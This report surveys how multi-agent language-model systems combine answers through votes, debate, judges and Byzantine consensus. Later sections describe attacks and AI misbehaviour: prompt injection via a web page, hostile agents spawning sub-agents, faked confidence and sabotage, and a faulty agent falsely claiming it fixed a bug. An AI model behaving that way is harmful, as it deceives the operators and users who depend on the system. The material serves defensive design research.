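Here θⱼ is the model's ability, dᵢ is how easy the question is, and aᵢ is how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. The function Φ turns the total into a probability. θⱼ, dᵢ and aᵢ are estimated from the models' answers, and the predicted probability is then subtracted from each actual result, which is 1 for right or 0 for wrong. If two models are still unexpectedly right and wrong on the same questions, something other than general ability and difficulty must connect them.

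On two large sets of multiple-choice results, this adjustment removed much of the correlation that the earlier methods had found, and some strongly positive correlations became slightly negative. Goel and colleagues had found that models were only slightly more alike on harder questions, and concluded that difficulty did not explain why more accurate models were more similar. However, they tested only whether difficulty explained that trend, not how much of the overall similarity was due to difficulty.

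The adjustment can also hide real similarity, because it estimates each question's difficulty from the answers of the models under study. If all of those models share a weakness, the method attributes the resulting errors to hard questions rather than to similarity between the models. When Jo and colleagues analysed only OpenAI's models, the models appeared almost uncorrelated. The correlations between them reappeared as the team added models from other companies, because some of the added models could answer questions that the OpenAI models got wrong.

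Jo and colleagues also prove that a flexible enough account of ability and difficulty can explain away any pattern of agreement, so statistics alone cannot determine how much agreement is excessive. Researchers have to decide which causes of agreement to treat as normal, justify that choice, and check whether their conclusions hold under other reasonable choices. For the larger of their two sets, Jo and colleagues conclude that some real similarity remains, because the models group more closely by developer and family than by skill. The smaller set contains too narrow a range of models to tell.

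Another approach is to compare models with people, as *The Oracle's Fingerprint* does. The average correlation between three companies' models was 0.77, while 0.1 to 0.3 is typical of human forecasters. The human figures come from other research, so part of the gap may be due to differences in the questions.

### Why shared difficulty still defeats a vote

An operator deciding whether three agents are worth paying for may not need to settle this dispute. Knight and Leveson argued that, in operation, it matters only whether programs fail on the same input, not why.

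A small calculation supports them. Suppose half of all questions are easy and half are hard, and each agent gets 10% of the easy ones and 70% of the hard ones wrong. Suppose also that the agents' errors are independent among questions of the same difficulty. Each agent is then wrong on 40% of all questions.

| | Two agents both wrong | Majority of three wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted from the 40% error rate alone | 16% | 35.2% |
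| Actual | 25% | 40.6% |

Controlling for question difficulty would leave no correlation between these agents, yet a vote of three is slightly worse than a single agent. Eckhardt and Lee described the same effect for programs whose inputs vary in difficulty.

Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026), in *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, found this effect in real models. They used Fermi problems, which ask for rough estimates of quantities that are hard to look up, such as how much coffee people drank at a conference. Fifteen open models gave 2.5 million answers to 529 questions. The researchers measured errors in powers of ten, so an estimate 100 times too high has an error of 2.

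They divided each error into two parts. One is the model's average error on that question, which all its attempts share, and the other is how far the particular attempt was from that average. If B is the average variance between attempts at the same question, and A is the variance between questions in the model's average error, then averaging N attempts gives a mean squared error of

(overall bias)² + A + B/N.

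More attempts shrink only the last term. In the typical model, A made up about 91% of A + B. Different attempts at the same question had almost completely uncorrelated errors, as a difficulty adjustment would require, but a team of thirty had an average error only 1.7% lower than a single agent's. If the attempts had also been unbiased on each question, the team's average error would have been 74% to 79% lower.

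Several attempts to make the agents differ brought little improvement:

- Raising the temperature made the answers more varied but changed the team's error by about 1% at most.
- Letting the agents read and revise one another's answers reduced the spread within teams by 93%, but left the error they shared almost unchanged.
- Mixing five models of similar accuracy reduced error by 6.6% compared with the average of their separate teams. The mixture did not clearly beat the best of the five, and none of 4,928 mixtures did significantly better than a team of copies of the most accurate model.

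Mistakes in the answer key could also make models appear to share errors, because several models that answered correctly would all be marked wrong. Fortuna and Bertalanič flagged 5.5% of the questions as possibly having an incorrect answer key, but removing these changed the models' average errors by only about 5%.

Knight and Leveson's argument therefore holds for predicting how well a vote will do, but the cause of a shared failure still matters for fixing it. If a question lacks the information needed to answer it, no choice of models will help, and the system needs another source. If the question is hard only for one family of models, adding a model from another family may be enough.

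How much a vote helps also depends on the mix of easy and hard tasks. If only 10% of the questions in the example above were hard, a single agent would get 16% of all the questions wrong and a vote of three would get about 10% wrong, so the same three agents would be well worth combining. A correlation measured on a benchmark is therefore a poor guide to how often agents will fail together on a job with a different mix of tasks.

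### Predicting which models will fail together

Measuring joint failures requires tasks with known answers, which may be scarce. The compression score of Tieman and Markou, described earlier, tries to predict joint failures from how two models answer unrelated open-ended prompts. To test it, they counted the cases in which at least one of two models was wrong, and calculated how often both gave the same wrong answer:

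rate of shared wrong answers = J × E.

J is the proportion of cases with at least one wrong model in which both were wrong, and E is the proportion of those joint errors in which they gave the same wrong answer. If at least one model is wrong on 100 questions, both are wrong on 40, and they give the same wrong answer on 24, then J is 0.4, E is 0.6 and the rate, J × E, is 0.24. Only J matters for the login reviewers, because one alarm is enough. In a vote on open-ended questions, E matters as well, because agents that make different mistakes do not vote for the same wrong answer.

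Tieman and Markou compared each pair's rate with a chance level based partly on how often the other 36 models gave matching wrong answers to the same question. Unlike simpler baselines, this accounts for wrong answers that almost every model is prone to give.

The more two models' compression patterns differed, the fewer wrong answers they shared, on all ten benchmarks. The relationship was weak, with an average correlation of −0.22 after adjusting for accuracy and similarity of meaning, and about −0.11 with a stronger embedding model for measuring meaning. Comparing compression patterns could help an operator shorten a list of candidate models, but it predicts shared errors too weakly to replace tests on real tasks.

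### The age of the evidence

Most of these figures come from models that developers have since replaced:

- *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* and the work of Goel and colleagues date from 2025 and cover models such as Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* used GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro.
- Begin and colleagues relied mainly on Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from 2024.
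- Nogueira and colleagues included some newer models, such as Claude 4.5 Haiku and DeepSeek-V3.2, but not the largest ones.
- Fortuna and Bertalanič tested only small and medium-sized open models, with extended reasoning turned off.
- Ron and colleagues used more capable models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, and Tieman and Markou's set included GPT-5.6. These too have newer successors.

It is unclear whether stronger models share more of their failures. In the multiple-choice studies, more accurate models made more similar mistakes. In the programming study by Nogueira and colleagues, stronger models' failures overlapped less with those of other models, probably because stronger models avoided simple mistakes that weaker ones shared. Stronger models also fail less often, so a team can become more reliable even if its members share a larger proportion of their remaining failures.

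### A procedure for measuring independence

Because the results vary so much with the models and tasks, operators should test the agents they plan to use. The procedure below combines the most useful parts of these experiments.

1. Collect tasks that resemble the system's real work, including rare and difficult cases. Choose a way to recognise failures that does not rely on the agents under test. For the login reviewers, the tasks could be past software changes with known bugs. Set some tasks aside for step 6.
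2. Run each agent several times on every task, without letting it see the other agents' output. Record the answers themselves as well as whether they were right, and record crashes and timeouts separately.
3. Count the tasks on which each pair of agents fails together. If the failures were independent, the expected number would be agent A's failures times agent B's failures, divided by the number of tasks. Make the same comparison between two runs of one agent.
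4. Apply the rule that the real system will use, such as a majority vote, to the recorded answers. Compare the result with the best single agent, and with repeated runs of that agent at the same total cost.
5. Repeat the comparison for each type of task and level of difficulty, and read some of the shared failures to find their causes.
6. Test the chosen team on the tasks set aside in step 1. To estimate the margin of error, resample whole tasks, because several runs on one task are not separate evidence about other tasks.
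7. Repeat the test whenever a model, prompt or tool changes, or when the system starts to receive a different kind of work.

Suppose reviewer A misses 40 of 200 known bugs and reviewer B misses 50. If they missed bugs independently, both would miss about 10 of the same bugs (40 × 50 / 200), so B would catch about 30 of the 40 that A missed. If they actually both miss 25, B catches 15 of those 40, half as many.

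Now suppose a second run of A would still miss 30 of those 40 bugs. B then looks like the better addition, even though it is less accurate than A. But its advantage is only five bugs, which could easily be due to chance, so the operator should test both options on more bugs before paying for a second model.

Such tests cannot show that joint failures are extremely rare. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, argue that experiments cannot justify the assumption of independence for software that must almost never fail. If a team completes 3,000 representative tasks without a joint failure, the true rate could still be as high as about one in a thousand, at 95% confidence. Showing that the rate is below one in a million would take about three million tasks without a joint failure.

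## Combining answers by vote, debate or judge

When several agents answer the same question, the system needs a rule for combining their answers into one. Different rules can give different results from the same answers.

### Five answers and five rules

Suppose five agents check whether a website's new login code ends a user's session at logout. Agents A, B and C answer yes, and D and E answer no. On similar past questions, A, B and C were each right 60% of the time, and D and E were each right 80%.

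A majority vote passes the code, three to two. Majority voting is the most common rule in debate systems. According to the survey *Multi-Agent Debate Strategies* (2026), 46.4% of them end with a majority vote, 13.4% with a judge's evaluation and 5.2% with a weighted vote.

A weighted vote gives more influence to agents with better records. An agent with 60% accuracy is right 1.5 times as often as it is wrong, and an agent with 80% accuracy is right four times as often. If errors are independent and both answers seemed equally likely beforehand, the system can multiply these ratios for the agents on each side. A, B and C together score 1.5³, or about 3.4, and D and E score 4², or 16, so the weighted vote rejects the code. But if D and E are copies that always agree, they should count as one agent with a score of 4, which makes the result nearly a tie.

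In a debate, the agents read one another's answers and revise their own. D might give in to the three agents that agree, or E might convince A and B by pointing to the faulty line. A judge, usually another model, reads all five answers and picks one. It can pick an answer that only one agent gave, and judging also works for essays and programs. In some systems, such as Mixture-of-Agents, a model writes a new answer from the candidates instead of picking one.

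The result of an external test doesn't depend on the agents' opinions. If a short program logs out and can still use the old session, D and E are right, however many agents disagree.

| Rule | Result here | What it needs | Where it breaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | Pass | Answers that a program can match | Most agents make the same mistake |
| Weighted vote | Reject | Each agent's results on similar tasks with known answers | The new task is different, or some agents are near-copies |
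| Debate | Depends on who changes their mind | Agents that can recognise a good argument | Agents follow the majority or the most confident speaker |
| Judge | Depends on which explanation it prefers | A judge that can tell right from wrong | The judge shares the error, or favours long answers or models like itself |
| External test | Reject, if the old session works | A way to check the answer | The fault lies outside what the test covers |

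Giving some agents more weight may add little accuracy. In *HCP-MAD* (2026), a bonus for agents that contributed more valuable insights raised accuracy on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, from 53.0% to 54.0%. Those percentages fit the 198-question version of GPQA, so the gain was probably two questions.

### Fifteen models on Colombian law

A vote can discard many correct answers. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026) gave 15 models 305 four-option multiple-choice questions. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model was right. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, was right on 90.5%, but a majority vote of all 15 was right on only 84.3%.

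For 300 questions, at least one model gave the right answer, and the vote was right on 257 of them. It missed the other 43 mainly because the models often made the same errors. On average, 87% of the models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option. The vote also gave every model equal weight, although the weakest was right only 57.7% of the time. The vote still beat the average model, which scored about 75%.

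The 98.4% figure overstates how much the models knew. If all 15 had guessed at random, at least one would have been right on 98.7% of the questions (1 − 0.75¹⁵). A judge has no good reason to choose a correct answer that was only a lucky guess. Some of the hardest questions also depended on a document the researchers had not supplied, or on a court ruling too recent for the models to have learned about.

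Manrique and colleagues conclude that no unsupervised rule, meaning one that works without known answers, can recover what the vote loses. However, they tested only majority voting. A weighted vote or a judge might do better, although setting the weights would require questions with known answers.

Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Debate Helps*, provide a way to calculate how much better another rule would have to be. They use the term recoverable headroom for the share of questions on which some agent is right but the vote is wrong. Here it is 98.4 − 84.3, or 14.1%. The gain from replacing the vote with another rule is

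H × R + N × I − V × L.

H is the headroom, and R is the share of it that the new rule recovers. N is the share of questions that no agent got right at first, and I is the share of those that the new rule gets right. V is the vote's accuracy, and L is the share of the vote's correct answers that the new rule overturns.

Suppose a judge chooses among the 15 models' answers, so that I is zero. If it recovers a third of the headroom but overturns 5% of the correct votes, it gains 4.7 points and loses 4.2. The loss is that large because the vote is right much more often than it is wrong. To match Gemini 3.1 Pro, the judge would have to recover half the headroom and overturn only 1% of the correct votes.

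Smaller teams also have room to improve on majority voting. *Minority Sentinel* (2026) analyses 1,754 three-agent debates in which the majority was right 74.3% of the time. Accepting the minority's answer whenever it was right would have raised accuracy to 84.3%.

### How a debate works

Debate might recover some of this headroom, because an agent with the right answer can explain it to the others. Choi, Zhu and Li (2025), in *Debate or Vote*, tested the usual procedure:

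1. Each agent answers the question without seeing the others' answers.
2. Each agent receives the question again with answers from the previous round, and writes a new answer. All the agents do this at the same time.
3. The agents repeat step 2 for a fixed number of rounds.
4. The system takes a majority vote on the final answers.

A majority vote without debate skips steps 2 and 3, so comparing it with debate shows what the discussion adds. Choi and colleagues tested five copies of a small model on seven benchmarks covering arithmetic, school mathematics, medicine, formal logic, everyday reasoning and judgements about which chatbot replies people prefer. The table gives the average percentage of correct answers.

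| Method | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| One agent | 72.1 | 62.0 |
| Majority vote without debate | 76.9 | 72.4 |
| Debate, all agents read all answers, 2 rounds | 73.8 | 69.3 |
| Debate, all agents read all answers, 5 rounds | 70.5 | 67.6 |
| Debate, each agent reads only some answers, 2 rounds | 73.3 | 69.9 |
| Debate through a central agent, 2 rounds | 65.5 | 60.9 |

Voting scored higher than debate on average with both models, and longer debates usually did worse. Much of the gap for Qwen comes from arithmetic, where voting scored 99% and the two-round debate 76%. Without that benchmark, voting and the best debate would be about level for Qwen, at 73.2% and 73.4%, but voting would still be ahead for Llama. Debate did slightly better than voting on medical questions with Qwen. In a smaller test with Qwen2.5-32B, voting and the best debates scored almost the same.

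### Why discussion may not help

Choi and colleagues explain the result with a model in which agents count answers. Suppose an agent's belief consists of six units for the correct answer and four for a wrong one, so it gives the correct answer 60% of the time. It then reads five answers, each with a 60% chance of being correct, and adds one unit to the matching side for each. If all five are correct, its belief in the correct answer rises to 11/15, or 73%. If all five are wrong, it falls to 6/15, or 40%. On average, three are correct and two are wrong, so its belief stays at 9/15, or 60%.

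If p is an agent's belief in the correct answer after a given round, then

expected p after the next round = p now.

Mathematicians call a process with this property a martingale. The proof requires each agent's belief to equal the average belief of the agents whose answers it reads, itself included. This holds for identical agents that all read one another's answers. In the experiments, the average accuracy of individual agents barely changed from round to round, as the model predicts.

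Discussion can make a majority vote less accurate even if each agent stays as accurate as before. If five agents are each right 60% of the time and err independently, their majority is right 68% of the time. If they then talk until they all agree, and each is still right 60% of the time, the majority is also right only 60% of the time, because whenever one agent is wrong, the others are wrong too and cannot outvote it.

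Choi and colleagues tried to reduce this damage. In one version, an agent kept its answer if it matched the previous round's majority. In another, an agent adopted the majority answer 30% of the time. With Qwen, these changes raised the average score of a five-round debate from about 71% to 75% and 76%, still slightly below the vote. When they instead stopped agents from abandoning correct answers, the score rose to 83%. A real system could not do this, because it would have to know the correct answers.

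Whether debate improves on the initial vote depends on whether agents respond to reasons or only to how many agents give each answer. In the counting model, a valid proof and a bad guess each count as one. *Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning via Confidence-Guided Adaptive Debate* (2026) contrasts this model with a 2025 model by Hu and colleagues, in which an answer that fits the truth well makes the other agents more likely to be right in the next round. Under certain conditions, debate in that model beats the initial vote. The proofs for the two models are compatible because they rest on different assumptions about the agents.

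### Replies from 2026

Two replies to Choi and colleagues tried to give debate the missing bias towards the truth. In *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) first sampled ten answers and picked five that were as different as possible. They also trained the agents to rate their confidence from 0 to 10 and take the others' confidence into account. They proved that beliefs drift towards the correct answer on average if more confident answers are more often right.

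With Qwen2.5-7B, ordinary debate scored 84.7% on school mathematics, a vote 90.8% and the improved debate 93.2%. On MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, the figures were 72.7%, 76.4% and 76.9%. The improved debate clearly beat ordinary debate, but it led the vote by only 0.5 points on MMLU, and the vote did not have the extra samples or the training. *Learning from Self-Debate* (2026) also uses training to break the martingale, by teaching agents to give more accurate criticism of the answers they read.

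Zhao and colleagues varied the agents by making small random changes to one model's weights. They then chose teams of four whose members tended to answer different questions correctly. With Qwen3-4B, a vote of 20 answers averaged 71.6% accuracy over eight sets of questions, and ordinary debate averaged 74.8%. Debate among the chosen agents averaged 76.2% or 77.0%, depending on whether the researchers used known answers to choose them. But one set of 60 moral questions accounts for most of debate's lead over the vote. Without it, the vote would average 77.5% and the three kinds of debate between 77.6% and 78.3%.

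Their other tests give better evidence that discussion can help. Applying a judge straight after the first answers raised accuracy only from 76.1% to 76.5%, but accuracy was 78.5% when the same judging step followed three rounds of debate. In another test, the researchers showed an agent either correct or faulty reasoning of equal length, with the stated answers removed. The correct reasoning moved the agent further towards the right answer, which would not happen if agents only counted votes.

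The same study measured the losses caused by debate. Zhao and colleagues used mathematics problems to choose one team of Qwen agents, then tested it on 300 questions from other subjects.

| Stage | Majority correct | At least one agent correct |
|---|---|---|
| Before debate | 72.3% | 84.0% |
| After 3 rounds | 75.7% | 77.7% |
| After 5 rounds | 76.3% | 76.3% |

Debate raised the accuracy of the majority vote by four percentage points, but the share of questions on which at least one agent had the correct answer fell by 7.7 points. By the last round, the majority was right whenever any agent was, so a judge that saw only that round could not have improved on the vote by choosing among the answers.

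### When one member knows more

Discussion helps more when members differ in ability. In *Multi-Agent Teams Hold Experts Back*, Pappu, El and colleagues (2026) let mixed teams of four models talk freely for four rounds before voting. The teams beat a vote without discussion on all five benchmarks tested, with 100 problems from each. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, they scored 28%, compared with 14% for the vote. They came within two points of their best member on four benchmarks but fell about ten points short on the fifth.

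In other tests, one agent received expert advice on how to rank 15 items for survival at sea. The team's ranking had an error 56% larger than the expert's, and 59% larger when the team was told who the expert was. In transcripts of a similar task set on the moon, the other agents often proposed a position halfway between the expert's and their own, and teams that compromised more did worse. Compromising also limited the damage from a member instructed to sabotage the ranking. These tests used two old models, Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o-mini.

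Combining answers is harder when no member has all the facts. Psychologists call it a hidden profile when the facts everyone knows favour the wrong option and the facts that favour the right one are scattered among the members. A review of human studies, cited in *Consilience* (2026), found that groups talked much more about shared facts than about unique ones.

Li, Naito and Shirado (2025) built 65 such tasks for *Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs*. In one, four agents must choose whether to evacuate people to North Hill or to one of two towns. All four know that a mudslide has blocked the walking trails to North Hill, so the towns look better. One agent also knows that the river is just below the bridge to the first town, and another knows that a dam is about to release water. The third knows that a supply truck was heading for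 the tunnel to the second town, and the fourth knows that a massive fire is blocking the truck. Together, these facts rule out both towns, and people can still reach North Hill by road.

Across 15 models, groups chose correctly 30.1% of the time, while single agents with all the facts did so 80.7% of the time. The agents could use the hidden facts once one of them mentioned those facts, but they rarely asked what the others knew. Larger groups did worse, but a simple structured procedure for communicating helped substantially.

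### Lying sources and hidden facts

Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes two experiments that call for opposite reactions to a claim that only one agent makes. In the first, a listener makes 10 to 15 decisions, such as which route to take, about a world it cannot see. Four scripted scouts send it partly overlapping reports, and one of them lies at a fixed rate. Nobody warns the listener that a source may be unreliable, but it can catch the liar by noticing when a report contradicts the others.

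Newer models generally coped better with the liar. As it lied more often, Claude Mythos 5 kept choosing the right route about 85% of the time, while Claude Sonnet models fell to about 62%.

The second experiment used hidden profiles, in which the facts shared by the whole group favour the wrong option, while facts held only by individual members should decide the matter. Groups of four agents chose between two options in decisions about hiring, investment or buying property. Over 400 trials per model, groups of Mythos 5 agents voted for the right option about 85% of the time. Groups of the other models did so only 17% to 36% of the time, worse than chance, although a single agent with all the facts was almost always right.

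A listener that is more sceptical of dissenting reports would do better in the first experiment, because the dissenting report is often a lie. In the second, the same listener would dismiss the member with the decisive fact. A more trusting listener would do better in the second experiment but worse in the first. Anthropic therefore argues that no single level of scepticism can fix both failures, and that trust has to depend on the circumstances. Courts, for example, discount witnesses who have something to gain but still protect a lone witness.

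The lying scout contradicts what others saw for themselves, whereas the member with a hidden fact contradicts only the conclusion that others reached without that fact. An agent could use this difference by checking whether two reports disagree about the same fact before deciding whom to doubt. Mythos 5 did best in the hidden-profile test and also did well against the liar, so a capable model can have both skills.

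### Diversity collapse

Discussion can also narrow the range of ideas a group considers. Chen, Tong and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Diversity Collapse in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, using more than 10,000 research proposals on 20 topics. For each way of organising a team, they ran 50 separate discussions per topic, mostly with agents based on DeepSeek-V3. They measured variety with the Vendi score, which estimates how many distinct ideas a set of texts contains. When five experts compared pairs of sets, they agreed with the score's ranking 87% of the time.

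Teams of agents playing junior researchers produced the most variety, with a score of 8.08, and teams of experts from different fields produced the least, with 4.65. Teams with a senior leader were about as repetitive as teams with no assigned roles. Seniority alone does not explain the repetition, because agents playing senior researchers produced more variety than those playing juniors when all members had equal standing. Chen and colleagues attribute the repetition to the combination of expertise and hierarchy.

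Adding agents produced few new ideas. When teams grew from three members to seven, the score per member fell from 1.03 to 0.47, which works out to about 3.1 distinct ideas for three agents and 3.3 for seven.

Agents started with more varied ideas when they wrote them down before seeing anyone else's, and they kept criticising one another's ideas for longer when they split into subgroups. But subgroups reduced variety in teams using the reasoning model o1-mini, and GPT-5.1 agents stayed close to the same ideas however the researchers organised them. Chen and colleagues attribute the collapse mainly to the way agents interact, but the GPT-5.1 result suggests that the model matters too.

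The collapse occurred between discussions, which ended up in similar places even though the ideas within each one spread out slightly around a common direction as it went on. Less variety did not mean worse proposals. The teams of experts scored 8.50 out of 10 for quality and the junior teams 7.88, although the judge was DeepSeek-V3 itself. The study did not test questions with correct answers, so it is only indirect evidence about how often discussion loses a correct answer.

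### Designing the final step

A system should record every agent's answer, reasons and sources before the agents see one another's work. This takes little extra work and lets the operator count how many votes a discussion corrects and how many it makes wrong. It also gives a later judge access to correct answers that the agents abandoned. If the discussion makes more votes wrong than it corrects, the operator can go back to the first vote.

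Agents that hold different information should exchange facts before opinions. An orchestrator can ask each agent to list what it has observed and where, then point out any fact that only one agent reports. The others can check that fact instead of judging it by how many agents report it.

Where a program can test the answer, the result should outweigh any number of opinions. The reviewers can help by turning their suspicions into tests. If E thinks the session survives logout, E can write a short test for it, and the system can run it whatever the other four believe. Someone still has to check that the test measures the right thing, since an agent that misunderstands the requirement can write a test with the same mistake.

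A program may be able to check parts of an answer even if it can't run the answer itself. When the models in the Colombian study wrote their own legal answers, only about half of the laws and rulings they cited were correct, and some did not exist. Looking up each citation in an official database would catch the invented ones, even if all 15 models had cited them.

If no test is available, a judge can focus on the questions where the agents' first answers disagree, which saves money and leaves fewer correct votes for it to overturn. The judge will then miss errors that all the agents share, so the operator should also have a person check a sample of the unanimous answers. Debate is worth trying when the agents have different knowledge or abilities, but two or three rounds are probably enough.

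## Faulty, compromised and hostile agents

Votes and debates work best when every agent is trying to help. But an agent may be broken or controlled by an attacker, and one such agent can sometimes mislead or stall all the others.

### Why four members are needed to tolerate one traitor

A bad agent that tells everyone the same thing is fairly easy to outvote. If a trusted program collects one vote from each agent, 2f + 1 agents are enough to tolerate f bad ones, because the f + 1 honest agents can outvote them if they agree. Outvoting is harder when agents message one another directly, because a bad agent can approve a change in a message to one agent and reject the same change in a message to another.

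*The Byzantine Generals Problem*, a 1982 paper by Lamport, Shostak and Pease, gave Byzantine faults their name. It describes generals who besiege a city and must agree on a plan although some of them are traitors. Lamport, Shostak and Pease proved that if the generals can send only unsigned messages, they can be sure of agreeing only when more than two-thirds of them are loyal. Tolerating f traitors therefore takes at least 3f + 1 generals, which means four for one traitor and seven for two.

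Agreement here means two things, as *The Generals* explains. All loyal generals must obey the same order, and if the commander is loyal, it must be the commander's order. To see why three members are too few, suppose an orchestrator tells agents A and B either to release a software update or to hold it. A and B then compare what they heard, in case the orchestrator is hostile. Two situations look the same to A:

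- The orchestrator is honest and tells both agents to release, but B is hostile and claims that it heard "hold".
- The orchestrator is hostile. It tells A to release and B to hold, and B truthfully reports "hold".

In the first situation, A has to release because the orchestrator is honest. A cannot tell the two situations apart, so it also releases in the second. By the same reasoning, B, which received "hold" from the orchestrator and "release" from A, has to hold. In the second situation, A and B therefore do opposite things, although both are honest.

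A fourth member, C, solves the problem. A, B and C each pass on the order they received, and each follows the majority of the three reports it has. If only C is hostile, A and B each have two true reports and at most one false one. If only the orchestrator is hostile, A, B and C all have the same three reports, so they reach the same decision.

Reaching agreement also takes more messages when there are more traitors. Anand and Pappas (2026), in *Resilient Consensus in Agentic AI*, note that exact agreement with f traitors takes at least f + 1 rounds. If some agents cannot contact each other directly, f must also be less than half the smallest number of agents whose removal would split the network.

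Unforgeable signatures remove the two-thirds requirement. B can no longer invent an order from the orchestrator, and if the orchestrator signs two contradictory orders, A and B can detect this by comparing them. University of Wisconsin lecture notes, also titled *The Byzantine Generals Problem*, state that the problem is then solvable if at least two generals are loyal. But a signature proves only who sent a message, so a compromised agent can still sign false messages with its own key.

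### What the guarantee leaves out

Honest agents can agree on a false answer. Four reviewers can follow the protocol perfectly and still approve the faulty code if they all overlook the session bug.

The limit f also has to cover every agent an attacker can reach. A group of 100 agents can tolerate 33 hostile ones, but if all 100 are copies of one model and read the same web page, a hidden instruction that works on one copy may work on all of them. Doubling the group raises the limit to 66 hostile agents, but the same instruction could then compromise all 200.

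The hostile share of a system may change if agents can start new ones. Suppose one of four agents is hostile and starts three sub-agents, each with its own vote. Four of the seven agents are then hostile, but a system of seven can tolerate only two. In their survey of multi-agent security, Yang and colleagues point out that a claim about how large a hostile share a system can tolerate is incomplete unless the system defines who counts as a member. One solution is to make sub-agents share their parent's single vote.

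*A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) adds that an infection or a compromised supplier can change the number of hostile agents during a job, and that language models' outputs vary by chance. It concludes that the classical guarantees do not apply to networks of language-model agents. That goes too far if an ordinary program runs the protocol and the agents only supply answers, because the program can follow the rules exactly. The objection is much stronger if the models have to reach agreement by talking to each other.

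### Language models trying to agree

Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer (2026), in *Can AI Agents Agree?*, gave groups of small Qwen3 models the easy task of agreeing on any whole number from 0 to 50. Each agent started with a random number. In every round the agents proposed numbers, explained them and voted on whether to stop. A run succeeded if two-thirds of the agents voted to stop within 50 rounds and all the honest agents then held the same number, one that an honest agent had started with.

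None of the 600 runs included a hostile agent, yet only 41.6% succeeded. The 14-billion-parameter model succeeded in 67.4% of its runs, and the 8-billion-parameter model in 15.8%. Groups of sixteen agents succeeded less often than groups of four. Telling the 14-billion-parameter model that hostile agents might be present lowered its success rate from 75.4% to 59.1%.

Berdoz and colleagues then added one to four hostile agents to eight honest ones. Groups succeeded less often, mostly because they ran out of time, and they seldom stopped with a wrong or inconsistent result. An operator can notice a stalled group, but a stall is still a serious failure if the job is urgent. The hostile agents had to send everyone the same message, so they were weaker than the traitors in the classical problem.

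Anand and Pappas ran a similar game with 15 honest copies of Llama 3.2 3B, an even smaller model. In theory, 15 honest agents can tolerate seven hostile ones, but these groups often failed with only two. The researchers then had a program remove the f lowest and f highest numbers sent to each agent before the agent saw them. If the numbers are 21, 23, 24 and 49 and f is 1, the agent sees only 23 and 24. In one test with two hostile agents, this filter raised the number of successful runs from one in ten to all ten. It also worked when f was higher than the number of hostile agents, which is useful because an operator rarely knows that number.

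The filter kept working beyond the theoretical limit, but the hostile agents made this easy by proposing extreme values, which the filter removes. An attacker that proposes numbers within the range of the honest agents' values could evade it. Plans and code reviews also cannot be sorted from lowest to highest, so agents that answer in words need another kind of filter.

### One faulty agent in a working team

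Many systems divide a job among agents instead of having them vote on it, so one agent's mistake becomes part of another's input. *On the Resilience of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Collaboration with Faulty Agents* (Huang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) tested six existing systems with one faulty agent in each, using GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o. The tasks were programming, tricky arithmetic, translation and judging chatbot answers.

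Two methods created the faults. In AutoTransform, a language model rewrote an agent's instructions so that the agent kept doing its job but added errors that were hard to notice. In AutoInject, a program intercepted the agent's messages and replaced some lines with wrong ones, by default a fifth of the lines in every message. The other agents did not know that the group included a faulty one.

| Structure | How the agents communicate | Average loss of performance |
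|---|---|---|
| Linear | Each agent passes its work to the next | 23.7% |
| Flat | All the agents talk back and forth as equals | 10.5% |
| Hierarchical | A higher-level agent oversees others that also talk to each other | 5.5% |

Huang and colleagues think the hierarchical systems did best because the agent at the top saw several versions of the answer and could compare them. The evidence for this is limited because they tested only two systems with each structure, and the systems also differed in size and in the agents' roles.

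Programming suffered most, with a loss of 22.6%, and translation least, with 4.7%. Code that ran but did the wrong thing was more harmful than code with syntax errors, which the other agents found more easily. In one example, the agents noticed a bug but accepted the same code after the faulty agent added a comment saying that it had corrected the line. Occasionally an injected error improved the result, because it was so obvious that the agents rechecked the work and fixed an older mistake as well.

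A fault did more damage in an agent that assigned work than in one that carried it out. In MetaGPT, a system modelled on a software company, the programming score was 26.8 with a faulty engineer and 22.0 with a faulty product manager.

The researchers tested two remedies on the more vulnerable structures. The Challenger is an added instruction for every agent to question the work it receives, and the Inspector is an extra agent that reads all messages and corrects errors before passing them on. One linear system of three coding agents normally solved 76.2% of problems, but only 43.3% after AutoTransform rewrote the coder's instructions. The Challenger raised this to 70.7%, the Inspector to 74.4% and both together to 75.0%, which recovers 96.4% of the loss.

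These remedies worked when only one agent was faulty. The Inspector could become the weakest point in a deliberate attack, because whoever controls it can rewrite every message in the system.

### Deciding which agents to trust

A group can give some members more influence than others. Asking the agents how confident they are is a simple way to do this, but a hostile agent can always claim to be certain. Lee, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults*, compared an earlier method based on reported confidence with their own, in which each agent does the following:

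1. Answer the question and score its own answer from 0 to 1.
2. Read the other agents' answers and score them, ignoring any confidence they report.
3. Discard the answers with the lowest scores, up to a fixed number F, but only if they scored below its own.
4. Revise its answer using the rest, then score the new answer and return to step 2.

The hardest test used problems from HMMT, a mathematics competition, with four honest GPT-5.6 Sol agents and three hostile agents. The hostile agents sent answers from a weaker model and claimed complete confidence. The honest agents began with every answer right. After six rounds, their accuracy was 10% with the method based on reported confidence and 93% with the new method.

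The test had three hostile agents out of seven, more than the classical limit of two. The result is consistent with the theorem, which covers the worst possible attack and decisions where no option is better than another. In this test, the honest agents could check the mathematics, and the attackers used only one tactic.

Discussion was also unnecessary here, because four of the seven agents started with the right answer. An immediate majority vote would have been right every time, with seven model calls per question. The new method uses 7 × (1 + 2 × 6) = 91 calls and still lost seven percentage points of accuracy. It is better seen as a way to limit the damage from discussion when agents have other reasons to talk.

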